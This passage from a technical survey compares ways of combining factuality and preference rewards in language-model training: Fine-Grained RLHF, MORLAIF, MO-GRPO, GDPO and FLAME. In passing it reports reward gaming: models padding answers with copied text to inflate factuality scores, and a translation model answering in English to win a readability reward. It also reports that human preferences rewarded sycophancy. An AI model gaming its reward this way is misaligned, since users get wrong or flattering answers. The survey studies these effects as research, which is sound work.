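Bowling and colleagues conclude that such constraints do not always fit their notion of a goal. A critic could just as well conclude that some sensible goals have no reward. For factual accuracy, the right kind of limit depends largely on who sets it. A company that promises a hallucination rate below 5% is promising an average, and may want policies ranked under that constraint. But the fact that other users received true answers gives a user no reason to accept a false one. A minimum standard of accuracy for each answer suits that user. It also satisfies independence, because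 each answer scores 1 or 0 and policies are ranked by their mean score.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied rules that rank policies by the average value of each objective. They proved that an ordinary reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can give the same ranking only if the rule is a weighted sum of those averages. Except in trivial cases, this excludes maximizing the worst objective, putting one objective strictly first, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and maximizing one objective under a constraint on another. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, likewise found that no fixed reward function can express a class of problems that includes constrained ones.

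The theorem requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate defend this strict requirement by arguing that training rarely reaches the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones matters. If the reward only has to rank one chosen policy first, a suitable reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. One could reward C-like answers with 1 and everything else with 0, but only after deciding that C was the goal. The theorem also doesn't rule out multiplying the two scores of each answer, because the average of the products is not a function of the two averages. The coin toss and a policy that always scores (0.6, 0.6) have the same averages, but their average products are 0.27 and 0.36. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) confirms that some tasks have no suitable reward, and gives efficient algorithms that check whether a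 particular task has one and build it if so.

Another objection is to the axiom that preferences must cover every pair of options. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals that people cannot compare or measure on a common scale. The axiom lets someone be indifferent between two options, but it requires them to have some view on how truth trades against appeal. The committee arguing over its train line in the decision support scenario may not have a complete preference that a reward could express.

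The dispute sharpened in 2021, when Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in "Reward is enough" that maximizing reward could account for intelligence as a whole, and that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith, Roijers and colleagues (2021) replied that weighted combinations miss solutions in the dents in the front and cannot express a strict priority such as "accuracy first, preference only to break ties". They also argued that keeping the scores separate is useful even when a weighted sum is the right rule, because the weights may change. At equal weights, A and B both get a merged score of 0.6. If the developer later raises the weight on accuracy to 0.8, A should get 0.78 and B 0.42, but the developer can calculate this only from the separate scores.

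## Adding up separate reward models: Fine-Grained RLHF and MORLAIF

A developer who wants separate scores but ordinary PPO training can build one reward model per objective and add up their weighted outputs. This linear scalarization has the limits of any weighted sum, but it is simple, and many later systems start from it. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used this method, which they call Fine-Grained RLHF, to train a question-answering model on relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. They also trained a copy of the model on ordinary preferences from the same annotators on the same questions, so the two approaches can be compared directly.

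### What the annotators marked

The questions come from ASQA, a collection of factual questions with more than one defensible answer. For example, "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two answers because Arthur Meighen took over from Robert Borden that July. The model receives Wikipedia passages along with each question, so it doesn't have to answer from memory. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a small model by current standards, on 1,000 human-written answers and had it answer the remaining questions. Fifteen crowdworkers, selected through a qualification test, then marked the errors in 2,853 training answers and 500 development answers. The resulting dataset, QA-FEEDBACK, was later used to test MODPO, an extension of DPO to several objectives.

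The workers marked three kinds of error, and each kind has its own unit of text. (A sub-sentence is a stretch of text between commas or semicolons.)

| Reward | Unit | What counts as an error | Annotator agreement | Reward model accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Sub-sentence | Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | 83% | 69.6% | 0.3 |
| Factuality | Sentence | A statement that the passages contradict or do not support | 92% | 77.8% | 0.5 |
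| Completeness | Whole answer | Missing information that the passages contain | 85% | 70.9% (on pairs) | 0.3 |

Workers looked for factual errors only in text they had not already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Factual errors made up 24% of the marked spans, but the true share of false statements was probably higher, because statements that were both false and irrelevant were counted only as irrelevant. Three quarters of the answers left out something the passages contained.

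For the preference data, the same workers compared four answers to each question in pairs, weighing all the errors they could find. Each task took about six minutes per question, compared with fifteen to write an answer from scratch. The comparisons were much harder to learn from. A reward model trained on them predicted the workers' choices only 57.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous than looking for one kind of fault.

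### A reward for every segment

The relevance and factuality models give each segment +1 if they find no error and −1 if they find one. The completeness model learns from pairs of answers, as an ordinary reward model does, and gives the whole answer a single score. PPO then receives this reward at each token $y_t$:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

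Here $L_k$ is the number of segments that reward model $k$ scores, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$. A token in the middle of a clause gets only the KL penalty. A token that ends a sentence gets 0.5 or −0.5 for factuality, plus 0.3 or −0.3 for the relevance of the sub-sentence it completes.

Suppose the model adds a relevant sentence with one comma and a wrong date. Its two sub-sentences earn 0.3 each and the error subtracts 0.5, so the sentence adds 0.1 to the reward, ignoring completeness and the KL penalty. With the right date it would have added 1.1, so training still favors a true sentence when the model can produce one. When it can't, guessing scores higher than leaving the sentence out.

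The example also shows that relevance can change the total reward more than factuality in any sentence with two or more sub-sentences, even though factuality has the largest weight. The training labels cover 15,438 sub-sentences and 5,011 sentences, although the sentence count excludes sentences whose only fault was irrelevance.

### Results on facts and on overall quality

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
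|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 human answers | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| Fine-tuning on all the human answers | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 answers, then preference RLHF | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 answers, then separate rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

The factuality column gives the share of sentences in which the factuality reward model found no error. Wu and colleagues trained the policy in the last row against that same reward model, so the score is biased in its favor. They therefore had workers mark errors in answers to 200 test questions, and the model trained on separate rewards again made the fewest factual errors. Its answers were more complete than those of the preference-trained model in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and the rest were ties.

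Workers also judged overall quality, which preference training targets directly. They rated the model with separate rewards better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, or 61 wins to 49 on 200 questions. That gap could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that accuracy improved without a visible loss in overall quality.

The comparison changes the timing of the rewards as well as separating them, because the separate rewards arrive segment by segment while the preference reward arrives once, at the end. An experiment in the same paper tested timing alone, with toxicity as the only objective. Scoring each sentence instead of the whole text lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.130 to 0.081. Some of the gain in question answering may therefore come from knowing where an error is rather than from separating accuracy from the other objectives.

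### What happens when a weight changes

Wu and colleagues then varied the relevance weight and left the other two alone.

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |

At a relevance weight of 0.4, factuality is barely above the 0.749 that the model had before reinforcement learning, even though the factuality weight is still 0.5. This may be because padding an answer with copied text raises the reward only at the lowest relevance weight. Under the reward formula, a true but irrelevant sentence copied from the passages, with two sub-sentences, earns 0.5 for factuality and loses twice the relevance weight. Its total is +0.1, −0.1 or −0.3 at relevance weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The longest answers did draw heavily on the passages,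 which fits this explanation.

Copied sentences are nearly always true, so they raise the share of correct sentences without correcting any errors. More than 80% of the factual errors that annotators marked were in the part of the answer that directly addressed the question. An answer with one wrong sentence and one true one scores 50%. Adding three copied sentences raises the score to 80%, but the user still gets the wrong answer. Some of the rise from 0.760 to 0.860 may come from added copied sentences rather than fewer errors.

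It can't be the whole story, as the runs with one reward removed show. These scores come from the development set:

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
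| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

When trained without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages, yet its factuality was lower than with all three rewards. Removing the factuality reward instead, which left only relevance and completeness, made factuality fall well below where it had started. That model answered directly, ignored the passages and hallucinated a lot.

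### Why preference training also reduced factual errors

Preference training raised the factuality score from 0.749 to 0.781, about half the gain from separate rewards. Human evaluators also found far fewer factual errors than before the training. The improvement is surprising because Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers overlook most factual errors.

The supplied passages probably explain much of the difference. Workers had the passages and a human-written reference answer on screen, so they could check statements against a text instead of searching the web or relying on memory. They had also passed a test in spotting errors. The language model had the passages too, so it could easily be accurate by following them. A reward model that learned to give higher scores to answers resembling the passages would reduce factual errors even if it couldn't recognize false statements. The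 scores fit this explanation, since preference training lowered relevance and raised completeness, as did reducing the relevance weight.

Wu and colleagues didn't run a version without passages, so the explanation is untested. The starting model also made mistakes in about a quarter of its sentences, and errors that common may be easier to train away. Either way, we can't infer much from the result about a chatbot that answers from memory when the judge has nothing to check its answers against.

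### MORLAIF and the choice of scalarization

Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (MORLAIF), replaced the annotators with a model. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared two answers and picked the better one on a single principle, "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". It repeated this for about a dozen principles, including factuality, sycophancy, toxicity and conciseness. Williams trained a separate preference model on the choices for each principle, combined the models' scores into one reward, and used PPO to train language models from GPT-2-medium to Llama-2-7B. GPT-3.5-Turbo had no passages or search results to check answers against, so its factuality choices depended on what it had learned in training.

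In live conversations, crowdworkers preferred the Llama model trained this way by a large margin over one trained with a single preference model. GPT-4-Turbo, which judged all the models, also favored using separate preference models, but the margin was smaller for larger models. Williams did not measure the factual accuracy of any trained model, so the experiment shows that separate scores can make answers better liked, but not that they make answers more accurate.

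The most useful result for accuracy concerns sycophancy. Williams fitted the weights of the sum to a dataset of human preferences, and sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, because people had preferred the more sycophantic answers. A single preference model would have learned this preference unnoticed. With separate models, a developer can set the weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new data. This slightly lowers agreement with the dataset, which may be worthwhile when the dataset rewards flattery.

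Williams also compared several ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_n$. Apart from the weighted sum, they included the minimum, a softened minimum, the median, a low quantile, the geometric mean $\sqrt[n]{R_1 \cdots R_n}$, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$\bar{R} - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - \bar{R})^2.$$

All of them beat the single preference model, and the differences between them were indistinguishable from noise. This seems to contradict the theory, in which a sum and a minimum can favor quite different policies.

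The test was narrow, though. Williams compared policies trained under the different rules only for GPT-2-medium, a model from 2019, and only by GPT-4-Turbo's overall preference. For larger models, Williams compared how well the combined scores predicted human choices. The rules can rank two answers differently only when neither Pareto-dominates the other, and the scores for several of Williams' principles, such as helpfulness, relevance and understandability, would often favor the same answer. With a dozen scores, one that differs from the rest also rarely has much effect on the mean or the median.

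A developer with one factuality signal and one preference signal lacks the many overlapping scores that make the choice of how to combine them matter less. Of the three invented policies in the previous section, the equal-weight sum ranks C last and the minimum ranks it first. Wu and colleagues saw factuality move by ten points when they doubled a single weight. Williams' finding probably holds for many overlapping scores and a judge of general quality, but it offers little reassurance to a developer whose two objectives conflict.

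### How reward scale overrides the weights

Factual precision runs from 0 to 1, and a preference model's scores can run over any range. Suppose that among several answers to one prompt, precision has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the preference score one of 1, and the developer gives both a weight of 1. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely GRPO's advantage $A$ follows each reward $R_i$ when the group is large:

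$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ that of the total. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, this reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$, which is about 0.10 for precision and 0.995 for preference. The developer asked for equal influence and got a ratio of one to ten. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, has the same problem, because dividing every advantage by the same number does not affect a correlation.

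Ichihara and colleagues demonstrated the effect with machine translation from English to Japanese. One reward measured accuracy against a reference translation, and the other measured how easy the Japanese was to read. Readability scores varied more, so GRPO optimized for readability. Llama-3.2-3B's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In some cases it answered in English, which the readability formula scored as very easy Japanese. GPT-4o-mini rated the trained model's translation above the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. A similar problem arises when an accurate but plain answer competes with a charming one.

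The imbalance can also arise by accident. *SeGDeP* (2026), a system that locates objects in images, summed its formatting reward over several items in an answer. The paper reports that this reward was typically four to five times as large as the others, which can change the balance between them even when the weights are fixed. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which one accounts for 91% of the quantity that GRPO normalizes by. Its remedy replaces covariances with correlations in the normalization and keeps the raw sum of rewards in the numerator, so it changes how far training moves on each prompt but not the balance between the rewards.

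The preference score's weight has no effect when every answer in a group is equally accurate, because only the preference score varies and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this cancellation for an agent with an extra reward for its predictions. Across a tenfold range of weights, the advantages peaked at about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend, and training collapsed every time.

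### Normalizing each reward first

The obvious repair is to put every reward on the same scale before adding. Ichihara and colleagues did this in 2025, and Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed the idea at NVIDIA with weights and one further step. For answer $i$ in a group, GDPO computes

$$A_k^{(i)} = \frac{r_k^{(i)} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A^{(i)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(i)}.$$

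It then normalizes $A$ across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this last step, some training runs failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues motivate the method with an example in which each answer in a group of two gets two rewards, each either 0 or 1. In the table below, the rewards could be "contains no false claim" and "the judge likes it". The table uses the standard deviation that divides by the group size minus one, and leaves out the batch step.

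| Rewards of the two answers | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GRPO gives the same advantage to an answer that is both accurate and well liked as to one that is only accurate. GDPO doubles the advantage of the first, so prompts where an answer meets both objectives count more in training.

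GDPO does not help in the last row, where one answer is accurate, the other is well liked, and the two signals cancel. With equal weights, the advantages are also zero for a group of three answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one objective and 0, 0, 1 on the other, because the two sets of normalized rewards are exact opposites. Liu and colleagues say GDPO would give non-zero advantages for this group, which contradicts their own formula. For two equally weighted rewards with correlation $\rho$, Ichihara and colleagues' result for separate normalization implies that the advantage has a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with each reward. This is 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, 0.32 at $\rho = -0.8$ and 0 at $\rho = -1$.

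In their instruction-following experiment, Ichihara and colleagues paired a preference model that tends to like long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference. With ordinary GRPO, Qwen's preference score rose from 5.55 to 5.81 and its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. With separate normalization, the scores ended close to where they began, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome for conflicting objectives, but a developer might equally conclude that training had achieved very little.

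### How well separate normalization works

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on calling software tools, solving mathematics problems and writing code. None of the tasks involved a factuality reward. A selection of the results:

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
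| | Answers over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Apps coding, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| | Programs with bugs | 20.3% | 18.8% |

The reward scales were unequal in tool calling, where the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. Dropping the division by the standard deviation did not help. Accuracy was 29.3%, and no answer had the right format.

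In mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained three models and tested each on five benchmarks. GDPO kept more answers within the length limit than GRPO in all fifteen comparisons, but it was more accurate in only ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. On AIME, GDPO left all three models less accurate than before training, by 0.4, 2.3 and 6.8 percentage points, though it reduced accuracy less than GRPO did while making answers much shorter.

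Putting the rewards on one scale did not make the weights reliable either. Keeping answers short is easier than getting them right, and the models learned it first regardless of the weights. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the length limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the 7B model the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect. Under GDPO, its AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. This is further evidence against treating MORLAIF's result as general.

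Other groups have found smaller gains or none. Hu and colleagues trained four coding models with seven rewards, and GDPO's average scores were within 0.2 points of GRPO's for three of them and 1.6 points higher for the largest. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), GDPO's held-out accuracy with three rewards was 0.446, compared with 0.397 for GRPO, whose runs varied widely. With a fourth reward, GDPO scored about 0.516 and GRPO about 0.519, although GDPO had earned clearly more reward during training. The results in *Two is better than one* (2026) are more favorable to separate normalization. A model trained with it held its peak accuracy, while one trained on the raw sum peaked early and then declined.

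The tests closest to factual accuracy involve images. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trains an image generator on two rewards, a checklist score for faithfulness to the prompt and a score from a model of human preference. Training on either reward alone lowered the other. Training on both with GDPO raised both, and improved faithfulness more than training on faithfulness alone did.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, trained models to describe pictures using three rewards similar to those of Wu and colleagues: the share of claims that are correct and refer to something visible, coverage of a reference caption, and quality of language. They normalized each reward separately. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on a measure of correctness and completeness (43.3 to 50.8), on questions answered from its captions (70.0 to 75.0) and in head-to-head preference (−34.0 to −3.8). CapRL,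 an earlier model built on the same base and trained for usefulness, did better on the questions (82.6), but its captions were three times as long as the base model's and its preference score fell to −50.6. Ye and colleagues report that separate normalization beat ordinary GRPO, though the gains over the base model come from the whole training method, including a rule that withholds the language reward from captions of the wrong length.

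Separate normalization has a drawback that matters particularly for factuality. It rescales each reward for every prompt, so two answers with precisions of 0.80 and 0.81 get the same factuality advantages as two with 0.30 and 0.90. If the small difference is a grading error, the model learns from that error at full strength. *RAGEN-2* (2026) formalizes this concern, showing that when GRPO divides by a small spread, the minimum noise in the update grows in inverse proportion to the variance of the rewards. The rate at which a policy can trade accuracy for preference also varies by prompt, which is hard to reconcile with treating a weight as a fixed exchange rate between the two.

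A fixed scale avoids both problems. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before training, and kept them fixed. This worked almost as well as normalizing within each group, and they conclude that a sensible scale matters more than the per-group step. However, the estimates have to come from similar data. Translation sets from different years had different statistics, and the researchers warn that such mismatches make training unstable. Correcting the reward also removed most of the difference between GRPO and separate normalization. In translation into Chinese, GRPO had won only 33.2% of comparisons with the untrained model, because most of its output was not in Chinese. A heavy penalty for using another language raised that to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for separate normalization with the same penalty.

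## Separate preference pairs for facts and helpfulness: FLAME

Many problems with summed rewards come from their scales. A preference pair has no scale, because it records only which of two answers is better. A developer who trains with DPO can therefore collect one set of pairs that ranks answers by helpfulness and another that ranks them by accuracy, and train on both. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama-2, a family of open models from 2023. The models are now old, but researchers still borrow from the method and argue about the paper's explanation of why models invent facts.

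### Factuality pairs and the biography pilot

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of ranking long answers by accuracy in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They sampled several answers to each prompt, estimated the share of true claims in each, and marked the answer with the higher share in every pair as preferred. One version checked the claims against Wikipedia with FActScore. The other turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", sampled 20 answers from a model, and scored the claim by how many gave the most common answer. This second version needs no reference text, but it relies on models giving inconsistent answers when they guess.

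Training Llama-2 7B on the Wikipedia-checked pairs raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 70% to 90%. Correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1 per biography, and false ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0. The version without reference text raised the share to 85%. The answers also became less conversational, and Tian and colleagues left open how best to combine such pairs with ordinary preference training.

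Lin and colleagues first ran a pilot on biographies, where accuracy was the only goal. They trained Llama-2 7B on biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183 others. They measured accuracy with FActScore, the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports. Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages to the pretrained model's prompt raised its score from 39.1 to 55.4, so the biographies it wrote with retrieval looked like ideal training examples.

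| Training | Examples | FActScore | Supported claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Fine-tuning | The model's own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuning | Retrieval-assisted biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | The more accurate of two own biographies preferred | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO | Retrieval-assisted preferred to own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

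The model trained on the most accurate examples was the least accurate. Lin and colleagues think this is because the retrieved passages contained facts that the model hadn't already learned. Training on such facts teaches a model to state things it hasn't learned, so it produces more false claims when someone asks about a person it has learned little about. They concluded that training examples should come from the model itself.

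Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, saw the same effect with a newer model but explained it differently. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B a reference document for the preferred answers but not for the rejected ones, its accuracy fell from 49.2% to 39.4%. They suspect the mismatch between the two prompts caused the drop. DPO can learn any consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers, and here only the preferred answers were generated with a document.

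The counts in both papers are more consistent with the second explanation. Gu and colleagues' model became less accurate and also wrote far more, going from 937 sentences on the test questions to 2,224. In the FLAME pilot, the worst model made about 48 claims per biography, although neither source of its training text averaged more than 37. Plain fine-tuning has no rejected responses to contrast with, and there the model trained on retrieval-assisted text scored only 2.2 points lower than the one trained on the model's own text. Unknown facts may account for that small loss, while the contrast between preferred and rejected responses may have caused most of the collapse.

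### Does training on unknown facts make models invent?

Fine-tuning on new facts causes errors. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of unfamiliar facts in a question-answering dataset. The models learned these facts slowly, and their tendency to hallucinate grew linearly as they learned them.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) recreated that experiment and looked for the cause. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. It stayed high when the training data contained only known facts.

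To find out why, they trained the model on which countries invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. Both kinds were equally unknown to the model, so if the cause were a learned habit of answering without knowledge, they should have done equal damage. With a million invented places, the realistic names caused drops of up to 39 points and the identifiers at most 4. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things, so that learning Bergadena is in Greece disturbs what the model has stored about Milan.

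This is strong evidence of forgetting, but it is less informative about invention because the test covered only questions that the model could once answer. A habit of making things up would appear mainly on questions it never could answer, such as those about the obscure people in FLAME's biographies. Interference and a habit of guessing could both contribute.

The distinction affects what a developer should do, because interference can be reduced while keeping the human-written answers. One method, *self-distillation*, penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an early snapshot. It cut the drop from about 15 points to 2 while the model still learned the new facts. On ordinary instruction data, it cut the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7, and a judge preferred the answers no less often. Mixing old facts back into the training data seems less effective. *How do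 language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that this only partly prevents the damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) instead adds a few known facts late in training to reduce hallucination.

Two studies used long answers to test FLAME's remedy, which is to train a model on its own text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) trained three 7-billion-parameter models on biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, with the same number of claims in each training example. The model's own text, with claims chosen at random, gave better accuracy than human-written text in only six of nine comparisons. After the researchers removed claims that a reference document didn't support, it gave better accuracy in all nine. Removing claims that a simple classifier flagged as probably false, based on the model's internal activations, improved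 accuracy even more.

That last method raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B's biographies from 29.6% to 76.6%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 63 to about 10. This means each answer had roughly 8 supported claims instead of 19. The model also declined to answer 29% of the time.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) compared several methods on the English Open Assistant conversations, which FLAME had also used. With Qwen 3 4B, FLAME's fine-tuning did no better than training on the human answers, with 34.0% of claims in biographies supported compared with 36.0%. The paper's own method kept the human answers but deleted every claim the model couldn't reliably recall when questioned about it. This raised the share to 56.2%, but the model refused to write 252 of 500 biographies and produced about half as many supported claims.

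These results support avoiding unknown facts more strongly than they support trusting a model's own text. Much of what a 4-billion-parameter model writes is wrong, and FLAME's fine-tuning stage used model-written text without checking it. The method may have worked better in 2024 partly because its main model had 70 billion parameters.

### How FLAME builds its two sets

Unlike biographies, some general prompts, such as a request for a bedtime story, need no fact-checking. FLAME therefore uses a model to classify whether each prompt requires factual knowledge from Wikipedia. The model classified 1,013 of 3,200 Open Assistant prompts this way. For each of these, Lin and colleagues replaced the human answer with ten answers from the pretrained model, given five similar prompts and their human answers as examples. The other prompts kept their human answers. The model fine-tuned on this mixture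 was the starting point for DPO.

For the DPO stage, the fine-tuned model wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 further prompts and rated their helpfulness from 1 to 5. The highest- and lowest-rated answers formed a helpfulness pair. For fact-based prompts, a separate fact-checker similar to FActScore scored the same answers. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of supported claims, $y_{\text{true}}$ and $y_{\text{false}}$, formed a factuality pair, provided that their helpfulness ratings $R_{\text{help}}$ were close:

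$$\big|R_{\text{help}}(y_{\text{true}}) - R_{\text{help}}(y_{\text{false}})\big| \le 0.5.$$

Suppose the model writes these four answers about Kilimanjaro (the scores are invented):

| Answer | Helpfulness | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid | 4.3 | 60% |
| Careful | 4.0 | 90% |
| Rambling | 3.0 | 70% |
| Terse | 2.3 | 80% |

The helpfulness pair ranks the vivid answer above the terse one. The factuality pair ranks the careful answer above the vivid one, and FLAME keeps this pair because the two answers' helpfulness ratings differ by only 0.3. Together the pairs favor the careful answer. If the careful answer's helpfulness rating were 3.7, the gap would be 0.6 and FLAME would discard the factuality pair. That would leave only the helpfulness pair, which favors the vivid answer, the least accurate of the four. The filter keeps the two sets from contradicting each other badly, but in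 the sharpest conflicts it leaves only the helpfulness pairs.

Separate sets don't remove the need for weights either. Suppose two answers appear in both sets in opposite orders, and a share $q$ of the training draws prefers the truer one. Let $m$ be how far training has raised the log-odds of the truer answer against the other. The DPO loss is lowest when

$$\beta m = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

At $q = 0.5$ the two orders cancel and the odds do not change, while at $q = 0.8$ the odds shift toward the truer answer. The sampling share therefore acts as a weight. FLAME samples uniformly between its sets of 18,603 helpfulness pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs. If this means equal shares, each factuality pair appears about four times during training and the average helpfulness pair less than once.

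### Results with Llama-2 70B

Lin and colleagues measured helpfulness as a win rate on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, with a GPT-4 model as judge. They compared each model with a baseline trained on human answers and then on helpfulness pairs alone, so the baseline's win rate is 50% by definition.

| Fine-tuning | DPO pairs | Win rate | Biography FActScore | Supported claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
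| Human answers | None | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Human answers | Helpfulness | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Human answers | Factuality | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Human answers | Both | 51.7% | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| FLAME mixture | None | 29.1% | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| FLAME mixture | Helpfulness | 50.4% | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| FLAME mixture | Both | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Training on helpfulness alone added about eight false claims and three or four supported ones to each biography. Training on factuality alone made the model more accurate, but it raised the win rate only to 40.8%, compared with 50.0% for helpfulness pairs. Training on both kept the win rate and recovered some of the accuracy. The full method scored 5.6 points above the helpfulness-only baseline, and 4.0 of those points came from the new fine-tuning mixture. Factuality pairs mattered more on AlpacaEval's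 fact-based prompts, where they added 4.8 points and the mixture added 2.3.

FLAME reduced the loss of factual accuracy that comes from training a model to be helpful, but did not eliminate it. Given five example biographies and no further training, the pretrained 70B model scored 53.1 for accuracy, with 13.5 false claims per biography. The model trained with the full method scored lower and made twice as many false claims, though it also made far more supported ones.

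The fact-checker was also weak. Its ranking of answers by number of errors correlated at only 0.34 with human annotations, but training on this noisy signal still changed the model's behavior.

### One composite score, or no sorting of prompts

Lin and colleagues also tried a composite score, with a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 5 on the share of supported claims, so one point of helpfulness counts as much as 20 percentage points of supported claims. Of the Kilimanjaro answers, the careful one would score higher (8.5) than the terse one (6.3).

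Without the new fine-tuning mixture, composite pairs gave a win rate of 50.1% and a FActScore of 45.1, compared with 51.7% and 44.9 for factuality pairs. With 805 prompts, chance can easily produce a win-rate gap of that size, so the composite pairs did no better and perhaps no worse. They replaced only the factuality set, so the experiment doesn't show how a single summed score would have done by itself.

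Sorting the prompts had a clearer effect. When the researchers built factuality pairs from every prompt, including requests for stories and opinions, the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%, while the FActScore rose from 45.0 to 46.8. In the fine-tuning stage, an unsorted mixture of human answers and the model's own lowered the win rate from 51.2% to 47.6% and the FActScore from 49.5 to 48.4. Also sorting the individual sentences of each answer made the results worse, probably because the classifier made too many mistakes.

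### An independent reproduction

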